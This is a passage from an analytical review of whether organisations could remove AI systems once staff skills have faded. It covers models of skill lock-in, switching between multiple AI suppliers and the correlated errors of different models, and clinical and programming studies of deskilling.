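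In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) independently built a very similar model and showed that lock-in is sensitive to whether workers are assumed to have the same skill. When they gave every worker the population's average skill, both high and low AI use were stable for values of *b* from 0.33 to 0.92. When each worker had their own skill, and kept the same habits long enough for it to adjust, the range narrowed to 0.79–0.96. People who keep working unaided stay good at it, so unaided work remains attractive to them even as average skill declines. Models that track only average skill therefore tend to exaggerate lock-in.

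The same persistent habits split the population into highly skilled people and people with almost no skill. This seems to make removing the AI system easier than if everyone were mediocre, because the skilled people can teach the others and take the hardest cases. But if they are 30% of the staff, they can do only about 30% of the work at first.

Frigerio and colleagues also include an effect that works against lock-in. AI-assisted work tends to look alike, so where originality matters, it loses value as more people use AI. In Lambiotte's version, a penalty of 0.15 at full adoption raises the return threshold by the same amount, from 0.32 to 0.47. Frigerio and colleagues found that more varied AI output weakens this effect. In one comparison, more varied output barely changed the value of *b* at which people took up AI, but lowered the value at which they went back from 0.79 to 0.65. The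 effect might help with advertising copy, but it would be missing from a lot of the work where removal matters most, such as reading mammograms, because originality isn't wanted there.

A much gloomier model comes from Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*. They claim that a society that delegates a skill to AI for a decade would need centuries of AI-free practice to recover it. The main reason is their assumption that people need existing skill in order to learn. During unaided practice, skill *H* grows as

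d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*),

where α is the speed of learning and ε, normally 0.01, is a small ability to learn from scratch. In Lambiotte's model a complete novice learns faster than anyone else. Here the novice learns at about 4% of the top speed. If α and λH are equal, getting from zero to half of full skill takes nearly seven times as long.

That is a big difference, but it isn't enough on its own to make recovery take centuries. Park and colleagues estimate the recovery time as about 1/(αε), which is 100/α, but their equation gives about 4.6/α to reach half of full skill and 6.7/α to reach 90%, because growth speeds up once people have learned a little. In their simulations, recovery took between 28 and 78 time units, depending on ε.

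Recovery takes centuries only if α is very small. Park and colleagues estimate it at 0.013 by fitting the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries from 2003 to 2022, with internet adoption standing in for delegation. If this is a yearly rate, as the size of the decline in scores suggests, recovery to half of full skill takes about 350 years. But the same fit gives a forgetting rate of 0.004, at which a decade of complete delegation destroys only about 4% of a skill. None of the fits that Park and colleagues report gives both a loss within a decade and a recovery that takes centuries. That result requires combining fast forgetting from one setting, such as endoscopy, with slow learning from another. An α of 0.013 also can't describe how fast people learn, because children who start school knowing no mathematics don't need 350 years to reach half of full skill.

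Their assumption about learning is more plausible for institutions. If the last people who can read scans unaided retire, a hospital has nobody to teach new staff, however keen they are to learn. Park and colleagues make a similar point when they recommend protecting training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships.

Park and colleagues also predict that skill will collapse once AI performs at about 85% of expert level. In their simulations, average skill is above 0.80 while AI is below 80% of expert level, but only 0.16 when AI reaches 90%. They estimate from benchmark scores that GPT-4 passed the critical level in March 2023. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raises final skill from 0.16 to 0.31, but raising it above 0.5 takes 40%. They call the threshold a hypothesis, since the evidence supports their forgetting rates but not a sudden collapse. Even the support for those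 rates is weak, because they set the rate for each group (students, endoscopists, pilots and users of satellite navigation) from a single figure, which the model was then almost certain to match.

### Managers who see it coming

Nobody looks ahead in these models, but *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) shows that foresight isn't enough to prevent the trouble. In its model, a manager chooses how much a worker uses AI, knowing exactly how fast the worker's skill will fade. AI can add value that doesn't depend on the worker's skill, value that grows with it, or both.

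Suppose an expert's unaided output is 1 and AI helps novices and experts equally. At one of their illustrative settings, the manager's best choice is to use AI for an eighth of the work. Output rises to 1.11 at first, but as the worker's skill falls to 0.875, output settles at 0.98, slightly lower than before AI. The manager still prefers this path because the gains come before the losses. A manager who cares less about the future, perhaps because of quarterly targets, will accept a larger eventual loss.

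This is a problem for the view that firms will notice a loss of skill and pay to prevent it, since they may notice and decide that prevention isn't worth the money. But even when adopting AI is a bad bargain, the AI can still be easy to remove. In the example, the worker keeps 87.5% of their skill, and removing AI would cut output by only about 11% at first. Removal gets much harder when the manager automates the task completely and skill falls to zero. Caosun and Aral also find that when AI depends less on the user's expertise, experienced workers can keep their full skill while less experienced ones lose all of theirs. Such a firm might be able to fall back on its senior staff until they retire.

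In *The Capability Transfer*, Catrinescu (2026) extends the model to a firm with junior and senior staff. Junior staff become senior by practising on work that AI doesn't cover, and the amount of such work shrinks as AI improves. In the baseline case, the firm loses no output until 2032, when it no longer has enough senior staff. Output is down by 1.5% in 2035 and 9% in 2050, but the firm's capacity to do work that AI doesn't cover is down by 41% in 2035 and 79% in 2050. A manager who watched only output would see almost nothing wrong while the firm lost much of its ability to fall back on its staff.

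Catrinescu's model is also the closest of these to workplace data. She chose its productivity gains, 49% for junior staff on routine tasks and 19% for senior staff on tasks that need judgement, so that the results of field experiments fall between them. The model reproduces the direction of a gap in US payroll data. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. This gives some support to the part of the model about hiring, but many other explanations would predict the same direction. Nobody has measured how fast AI takes over work that needs judgement, which Catrinescu describes as her least certain number. The payroll data also don't show whether the remaining staff could take over from AI. Lambiotte did not calibrate his model against data.

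### When somebody orders the return

In Lambiotte's model, no manager can tell everyone to stop using AI. Suppose one could, with *b* at 0.6 and a speed of learning of 0.2 per week. Individual workers would stay locked in, because *b* is well above 0.32, but an order would prevent them from giving up after two weeks. Starting from zero, the staff would overtake AI-assisted work in under five weeks, and after about 11 weeks their extra output would have made up for the early losses. In this case, the lock-in comes from each worker deciding alone, so ordinary management could break it.

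An outage or a ban would also force people back to working without AI, since it brings *b* down to zero, where the model has no trap. The time test addresses whether the work could survive that return. At the same speed of learning, staff with no skill left would need about eight weeks to reach 80% of expert output. A claims department might manage that with a backlog, but a hospital that can tolerate only a few days of reduced capacity could not. The model therefore gives more support to the claim that people won't choose to stop using AI than to the claim that they couldn't stop.

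Hiring could shorten the eight weeks, but Lambiotte's model doesn't include a market for experts. One hospital can recruit skilled readers from others that have kept them. If hundreds of hospitals lose the same AI system on the same day, they will compete for the same few people, which is why the warnings from Kim and colleagues about national failures are harder to dismiss than those about a single firm. Shared knowledge could also decline. In the economic model of *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, sufficiently accurate AI advice can weaken people's reasons to learn until general knowledge eventually vanishes, a loss no hospital could fix with its own training budget.

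AI that rewards expertise would weaken the trap, because users would have a reason to stay skilled. Lambiotte tested this in a version of the model with the penalty for similar work and some random choices. The range of *b* in which a population could get stuck was 0.24 wide when pay for AI-assisted work did not depend on skill. It narrowed to 0.14 when skill added 0.2*s* to that pay, and to 0.05 when skill added 0.4*s*.

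None of this helps much if AI does the work better than experts. With *b* above 1, even a fully skilled workforce would lose by going back, with or without hysteresis. Anyone who wants removal then needs a reason that the payoffs leave out, such as safety or keeping people in charge of important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is strongest here, because a firm that goes back alone will lose business to those that don't. A law that applied to every competitor in a country would remove that disadvantage among them, but foreign firms might still benefit, and the companies with the most to lose could be rich enough to block it.

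## The view that replaceable suppliers are enough

A hospital that can no longer read scans without AI has a serious problem only if it might one day have no AI. If four companies sell scan-reading tools of about the same quality, the hospital can lose any one of them and keep reading scans. On this view, an organisation can let its staff lose their unaided skills wherever AI does the work well, and should spend the money saved on being able to change AI systems quickly. The trap in Lambiotte's model then doesn't matter, because nobody needs to get out of it.

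### The case for letting a skill go

People have given up many skills with no obvious harm. Few engineers can still use a slide rule, and an engineer whose calculator breaks can borrow another. Maintaining the skill would take hours of practice every year, and engineers would need it only if every calculator failed.

Some clinicians apply similar reasoning to medicine. In *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) expect AI to free doctors for complex decisions, difficult procedures and time with patients, as calculators freed mathematicians for harder problems. They think deskilling becomes a legitimate worry only when AI fully automates a task, which they consider a long way off. As evidence of "upskilling", they cite a study in which radiology residents who used an AI tool to score lung disease made fewer errors and agreed with each other more. But the residents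 had the tool while scoring, so the study is weak evidence of what they could do after losing it. Oettl and colleagues concede that "never-skilling", where trainees rely on AI before they have learned the basics, is a greater long-term threat than deskilling.

A better argument for this view is that a rival's model is ready sooner than staff who are out of practice. At the learning speed used earlier, staff with no skill left needed about eight weeks to reach 80% of expert output. A substitute slightly worse than the old system would outperform them from the first day, provided the hospital had already tested it. Substitutes also keep getting cheaper. Chen (2026) estimates in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the cost of a given amount of frontier capability fell about 14-fold across models released from 2024 to 2026.

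### Who favours several suppliers

In August 2025 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, launched USAi, a platform with models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Washington Technology's *GSA introduces USAi.Gov to streamline AI adoption across government* (2025). The USAi website advertises a "multi-model" assistant and a single programming interface to all the models, much like the insurer's interface layer but on the scale of a government. FedScoop quotes a GSA official, Whitman, on the reason: "Every week you have a new model that is potentially outperforming another." The aim was to let agencies compare models and use the best, but the platform also gives them a ready fallback as a by-product. The Pentagon has similarly added Grok and ChatGPT to a portal that already offered Gemini, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT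 join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue more generally, in *AI as Normal Technology*, that policymakers should aim for resilience, meaning the capacity to deal with harm when it comes. Among other measures, they propose promoting competition, including through open models whose weights anyone can download. When many applications rely on one model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they add that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a customer may have a decent substitute that no supplier can withdraw.

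This is a good argument for having several suppliers, but not for letting people lose their skills. Narayanan and Kapoor expect human control to remain central to how organisations use AI, and they want governments to invest in training workers. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones. A slow loss of skill across a profession is arguably a diffuse risk. They also accept that promoting competition could make a superintelligent AI, if one ever exists, harder to control.

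### Quality, capacity and judgement

The substitute has to be nearly as good as the system it replaces, which seems realistic for general language models. A specialised tool may have few rivals, and the London breast-screening study suggests that even a good tool can behave quite differently at two centres.

The remaining suppliers also need enough spare computing capacity. Suppose three suppliers share a market equally and each uses 80% of its capacity. If one disappears, each of the other two must handle half as much work again, which would take 120% of its capacity. With *n* equal suppliers, the rest can absorb the loss of one only if each normally uses no more than (*n* − 1)/*n* of its capacity, or 67% for three. One insurer changing suppliers would add little demand, but when a supplier fails, all its customers will be looking for capacity in the same week. A customer that has reserved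 capacity is much safer, though it has to pay for capacity it rarely uses.

Someone also has to judge whether the substitute's output is any good. Oettl and colleagues say that managing and validating medical AI "demands deep medical knowledge", which counts against using the calculator precedent as a reason to stop teaching it. An organisation could instead use one AI system to check another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by using one model's answers as the marking key for others. The key model's scores were too low for models more accurate than itself and too high for less accurate ones, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. An insurer that used its old model to choose a successor would therefore tend to overrate the worse candidates and underrate the better ones.

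Using a judge from a different family of models may not help much. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models judge the same true and false claims, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one method of reading them, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but both models in a mixed pair still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another method, mixing families made the result slightly worse. Relying on replaceable suppliers therefore still requires some skilled people, although far fewer than doing all the work would.

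### Do different models make different mistakes?

If an organisation removes a model because it gets certain cases wrong, a substitute is useful only if it gets those cases right. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the error rates of two models, and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. The share of cases that both get wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

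Suppose the old model and its substitute are each wrong on 8% of cases. If their errors were independent, the substitute would fail on 8% of the cases that the old model got wrong. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, it would fail on about 60% of them.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) report that correlation in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the models made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), the three judges provided about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

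Kim, Garg and colleagues had found a similar pattern on a larger scale. They compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models' answers to another 12,032. When two of the 71 models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Among the 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Accuracy was also linked with shared errors in a third comparison, in which 20 models rated how well applicants fitted a job.

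This puts two of the view's requirements in conflict, since customers want a substitute that is as good as the old model but makes different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open-weight ones, but the small models were right just 66% of the time, against 92% for the three frontier judges. The conflict may not arise in every case. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the two best performers over 62 tasks, Claude and Gemini, had almost uncorrelated errors (0.12), while the errors of the weaker models correlated at about 0.90. A customer would have to measure the correlation on its own cases.

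Sometimes every model fails on the same problem. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 5.2%. On 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models tested failed on the same 7.9%. When Chen asked 79 graduate science questions without answer options, every model failed on the same 12.7%, but with options, at least one model answered each question correctly. When dozens of models choose from a short list, some will probably guess correctly. Few real jobs come with a list of options, so multiple-choice tests could make a pool of suppliers look safer than it is. These percentages are based on small counts, with between 5 and 17 problems in each set that every model failed.

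In the same data, the best single model failed on 16.4% of the mathematics problems, and some other model solved about two-thirds of those. But it is hard to know which model to believe. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of its questions. A majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, because models that erred usually chose the same wrong option.

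Voting works better in some programming tests. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) used AI to repeat a 1986 experiment in which human programmers independently wrote the same program and made many of the same mistakes. On a million test inputs, two or more of the 48 AI-written programs failed on the same input 429 times, against about 115 expected by chance. But taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain probably came from outvoting one very faulty program, which produced more than half of all the failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 problems and found that voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent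 faults would have allowed.

Choosing suppliers carefully also helps a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models construct their text by checking how much better two models' answers compress together than apart. When groups of five models decided answers by majority vote, groups chosen to differ in this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. This check is probably a better guide than counting suppliers, and a buyer could run it before signing a second contract because it needs only the models' answers to ordinary prompts.

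### Losing several suppliers at once

Models from different companies may fail together because they learned from much the same material. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions, and suggests overlapping internet data, similar training on human preferences and similar architectures as reasons. Those figures probably exaggerate the similarity, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Shared data could also cause a legal problem. If a court ordered companies to withdraw any model trained on a certain collection of medical records, a hospital might lose its tool and its substitute on the same day.

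New inputs can mislead several models too. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and examined the part of each trade not explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value. This part was more correlated among more capable models, and coming from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging across more models could reduce its variance only by about half. In simulated markets run entirely by AI traders, false commentary that the asset was overvalued raised pricing errors to five to seven times the baseline. Each market used a single model family, so the simulation didn't test a mix, but the commentary misled all three families. An insurer might see something similar if fraudsters learned to word claims in a way that fooled most language models.

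Two suppliers that share a cloud host can fail in the same outage, but this problem is easier to deal with. The customer can ask each supplier where its model runs, or keep an open-weight model on its own hardware, which would also protect the customer if a supplier went bankrupt.

Having replaceable suppliers wouldn't protect a customer against a government order covering all AI systems of the kind it uses. In February 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred it from federal contracts, as Toh and Mullins (2026) describe in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*. That order was aimed at one company, so other suppliers could compete for the work. If a regulator banned AI from deciding insurance claims, an insurer couldn't comply by switching to another AI supplier.

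### One product or every product of its kind

Correlated errors matter much less when a supplier goes bankrupt, raises its prices or drops a product. The old model's answers were good enough for the customer, so a substitute with the same weaknesses leaves the customer no worse off. These are probably the most common reasons for changing AI systems, and the case for replaceable suppliers is strong when they apply. Replaceable suppliers also help when an update breaks one company's model, as long as the rival's model doesn't have the same fault.

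This view differs from the other two over faults that AI systems of the same kind share. An insurer can partly check whether a rival model shares its own model's faults. Suppose it collects 200 claims that its model sorted wrongly and gives them to a rival that is normally wrong on 8% of claims. If the two models' errors are independent, the rival should get about 16 of the 200 wrong. If their errors correlate as strongly as those of the three frontier judges, it will get about 119 wrong, and changing suppliers will leave most of the claims wrongly sorted. The insurer would then need people or older software for those claims. Supporters of exit plans would have paid to keep some of those people in practice, while those who expect dependence to win doubt that an insurer facing competition could have afforded to.

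## Do skills fade under AI, and do they come back?

Suppose an insurer does need people for the claims that every AI system gets wrong. Whether its staff can do the work depends on how much skill they lost while AI sorted the claims and how fast they can regain it. The mathematical models of erosion use assumed rates for both the loss and the recovery. Researchers have started to measure how skills fade under AI, with mixed results, but have hardly begun to measure how skills return.

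The debate often mixes up deskilling, whether people forget a skill or never learn it, with a more immediate effect: people can do worse work while they lean on an AI system, because they accept its mistakes. A radiologist who misses a tumour because the AI marked the scan as clear may do fine as soon as the AI is gone. One who is out of practice may need a few weeks, and one who never learned may need years of training. (*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds "mis-skilling", in which people absorb an AI system's errors as if they were correct. Retraining them could be slower, since they have something to unlearn.)

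### Mistakes people make while using AI

Wrong advice can mislead even experienced people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from what they thought was a new AI tool. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Real tools make far fewer mistakes and no patient depended on the answers, so these figures probably overstate what happens in a clinic.

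People using AI can also miss what it misses. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten readers from the UK's breast-screening service read the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Without the prompts, the median reader found 71% of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark, but with them only 39%. The researchers had deliberately picked cases with many AI errors. Still, the readers' better results without the prompts show that they had kept the skill. This kind of harm gives a hospital a reason to remove an AI system, and it doesn't make removal any harder.

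### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma or cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen. They were taking part in a trial in which the tool turned on or off automatically depending on the date, so their endoscopists still did some colonoscopies without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the tool arrived with those from roughly the three months after.

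They analysed 1,443 unaided colonoscopies by 19 endoscopists, each of whom had already done more than 2,000. The endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the tool was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so the true fall could be small or more than a third of the original rate. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but these are rare, and the data would also fit a rise or fall of nearly half.

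This was a before-and-after comparison, and a lot else changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that fatigue or haste alone might have led doctors to find fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues could not check this directly because they had no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, considers the missing data important and also suspects that the patients differed in ways the adjustment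 missed.

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that some of the fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, also had the biggest fall, of 12.1 points.

Deskilling alone doesn't easily explain the results with the tool switched on. If the tool helps and the only other change was a loss of unaided skill, endoscopists using it should have found adenomas in more patients than the 28.4% recorded before the centres had it. They found them in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3%. An earlier randomised trial of the same tool had found a relative improvement of about 20%, which would have meant a rate of about 34%. The drop from 28.4% could be chance, but it suggests that something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, was lowering detection in all colonoscopies that winter.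 Or the endoscopists may have become less watchful whether the tool was on or off.

The same figures lead Budzyń and colleagues to suspect that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the endoscopists in the unaided groups had been using AI on other patients and had become worse at working without it. Zhou replies that nobody can tell without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial's unaided group had used AI.

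Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter on *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, call this "skill reallocation". They think an endoscopist who can count on the AI to spot growths may pay less attention to spotting them and more to other tasks, such as making sure the camera sees the whole bowel wall. An experiment by Troya and colleagues provides some evidence for a change in habits, as endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on.

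Whether people have changed a habit or lost a skill matters a great deal when removing an AI system. An endoscopist who has stopped searching the edges of the screen could probably start again within days of being told to, whereas a lost ability to recognise flat adenomas might take months to rebuild. The two can't be told apart in the Polish data. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their work as "hypothesis-generating" and say trials now need to establish whether the effect is real.

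### Two studies that found no decline

Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found direct evidence on loss of unaided skill only in the Polish study. But Sánchez chose studies by judgement and didn't aim to be exhaustive. At least two other colonoscopy studies address the same question, and neither found a decline.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. The study compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI to 2,356 without it, matched on patient characteristics. Detection without AI did not decline over the three years. Endoscopists who started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving in the rooms without AI, while those who started lower stayed about the same. The study covered 53 endoscopists, according to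 the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), and excluded colonoscopies by novices.

Three years is long enough for a real loss of skill to show up, but also long enough for ordinary learning to hide one. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the result as reassuring, points out that some of the researchers had developed the AI system. (It also says that the Polish decline was worst among less experienced endoscopists, which is a mistake, because all 19 were experienced.)

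*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that comes closer to testing removal. Thirteen endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, before AI, with AI and after its removal. The main measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced endoscopists, that share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven inexperienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the inexperienced group did no better or worse after AI than before it.

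| Study | Endoscopists | When they worked unaided | Unaided detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19, all experienced | On some days, in the first months of AI use | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues | 53, no novices | In rooms without AI, over three years | Did not decline |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 13, of whom 7 inexperienced | Before AI arrived and after it had gone | No significant change |

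Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any deskilling may wear off once the AI is gone. That would be good news for anyone planning to remove an AI system. But the Norwegian trial included no unaided colonoscopies during the AI phase, so it can't show whether unaided detection fell and recovered or never fell. The results also average over each endoscopist's whole last phase, which had a target of at least 100 colonoscopies, so a drop in the first two weeks would have been hard to see.

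"No significant change" is also compatible with a wide range of effects. For the experienced group, the odds of detection after AI, relative to before, have a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. At the bottom of that range, detection would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as big a drop as the Polish one. The results for beginners are even less certain, because three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. The beginners were also gaining experience throughout, which could have masked a loss. And since AI made no measurable difference to how many polyps the experienced endoscopists found, they may never have relied on it much.

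The colonoscopy studies give some reason to think that people pay less attention while AI is around, but no good evidence that experts suffer a lasting loss of skill. They are also a fairly mild test of deskilling, because the endoscopist still steers the camera and looks at every image, while the AI only draws boxes on the images. People get much less practice when an AI system produces a finished piece of work.

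### A year of AI in radiation oncology

Before a cancer patient has radiotherapy, specialists called dosimetrists plan how to deliver enough radiation to the tumour while sparing the organs around it. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) is a year-long study of a North American hospital system that had just started using AI to draft these plans. The study involved 42 doctors, physicists, dosimetrists and administrators, and used 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which people talked through their work as they did it.

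By the hospital's own measures, the system made planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But after a few months, some specialists said their judgement felt duller. One dosimetrist used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand, but now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists in the study said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand, and one doubted she could keep up with her caseload without the AI.

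During one workshop, Ehsan and colleagues asked "a couple of dosimetrists" to produce a plan from scratch without AI. They managed it, but it took longer than it used to, and they were uncomfortable doing it. The researchers call the exercise informal and give no times, so we can't tell how much slower the dosimetrists were. The exercise also had no baseline from before the AI arrived and no comparison group that had never used it.

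This is weak evidence about how much skill people lose, but it helps show what the loss might look like. The dosimetrists could still do the job, only more slowly, so they would have passed a test of whether they could plan without AI. When the AI is removed, speed matters as much as ability. If planning by hand takes 50% longer than it once did, the same staff can finish only two-thirds as many plans, and the backlog starts on the first day. The administrators couldn't see the slowdown in their figures because they only measured work done with the AI. An accounting firm that lost its software had a similar problem, with much less warning.

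### Learning a skill with AI from the start

The evidence that AI gets in the way of learning is stronger, because it includes a randomised trial. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but didn't know Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write complete and correct solutions. They all then took a quiz without AI on reading Trio code, finding errors in it and explaining the ideas behind it.

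The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67% (InfoQ, 2026). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on finding errors, the skill people would most need if they had to check an AI system's code or take it over. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because its members ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, notes that the participants knew a quiz was coming. This gave them more reason to learn than most people have at work, where the gap might be wider.

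Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Those who handed over the coding, gradually came to rely on the AI, or kept asking it to fix their errors averaged between 24% and 39%. Those who asked it for explanations, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, averaged between 65% and 86%, about as well as the group without AI or better. Each pattern had only about four people, and they chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions.

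The trial measured learning with a quiz straight after a single session. It doesn't show how the groups would have compared a month later, or whether another hour of practice without AI would have closed the gap. The lost learning would hardly matter for removing AI if an hour were enough, but if the gap grows with every new package a programmer learns with AI, a firm could end up with senior staff who have never understood much of the code they are responsible for.

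Other studies suggest the same but are less conclusive. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last round, and people asked more often when help cost them less. The first round gives some indication of their initial ability, but people chose whether to ask, so the help may not have caused the difference. Shen and Tamkin also cite an experiment by Wiles and colleagues, who likened AI to an "exoskeleton" for consultants without technical training. The consultants could do data analysis with AI but not after it was taken away. They had never been able to do the analysis on their own, so they hadn't been deskilled, but their employer would still lose that work if it removed the AI.

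Over longer periods, the results seem to depend on whether people expect to have to perform without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The study links a pattern in their practice records to AI use. This pattern was associated with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those on the rosters for two major competitions that ban AI. Competitions like these select people who are already good, and they may use AI to practise more rather than to avoid practising. A firm that never tests its trainees without AI can't assume they will use it that way.

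Some trainees do learn better with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, though the study was retrospective and covered only six people. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised stitching a kidney wound with a surgical robot while AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. They stayed ahead of a control group in three test sessions without the guidance. These trainees had to make every stitch themselves, whereas Shen and Tamkin's programmers could get the whole answer from the AI. That probably explains much of the difference in results, and it suggests that employers can choose AI tools that leave trainees able to work alone.

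### What pilots kept and what they lost

Airline pilots have worked with automation for far longer than doctors or programmers have worked with modern AI. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested the skills of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft by hand and scan its instruments properly, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the reasoning that automation normally does for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and noticing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

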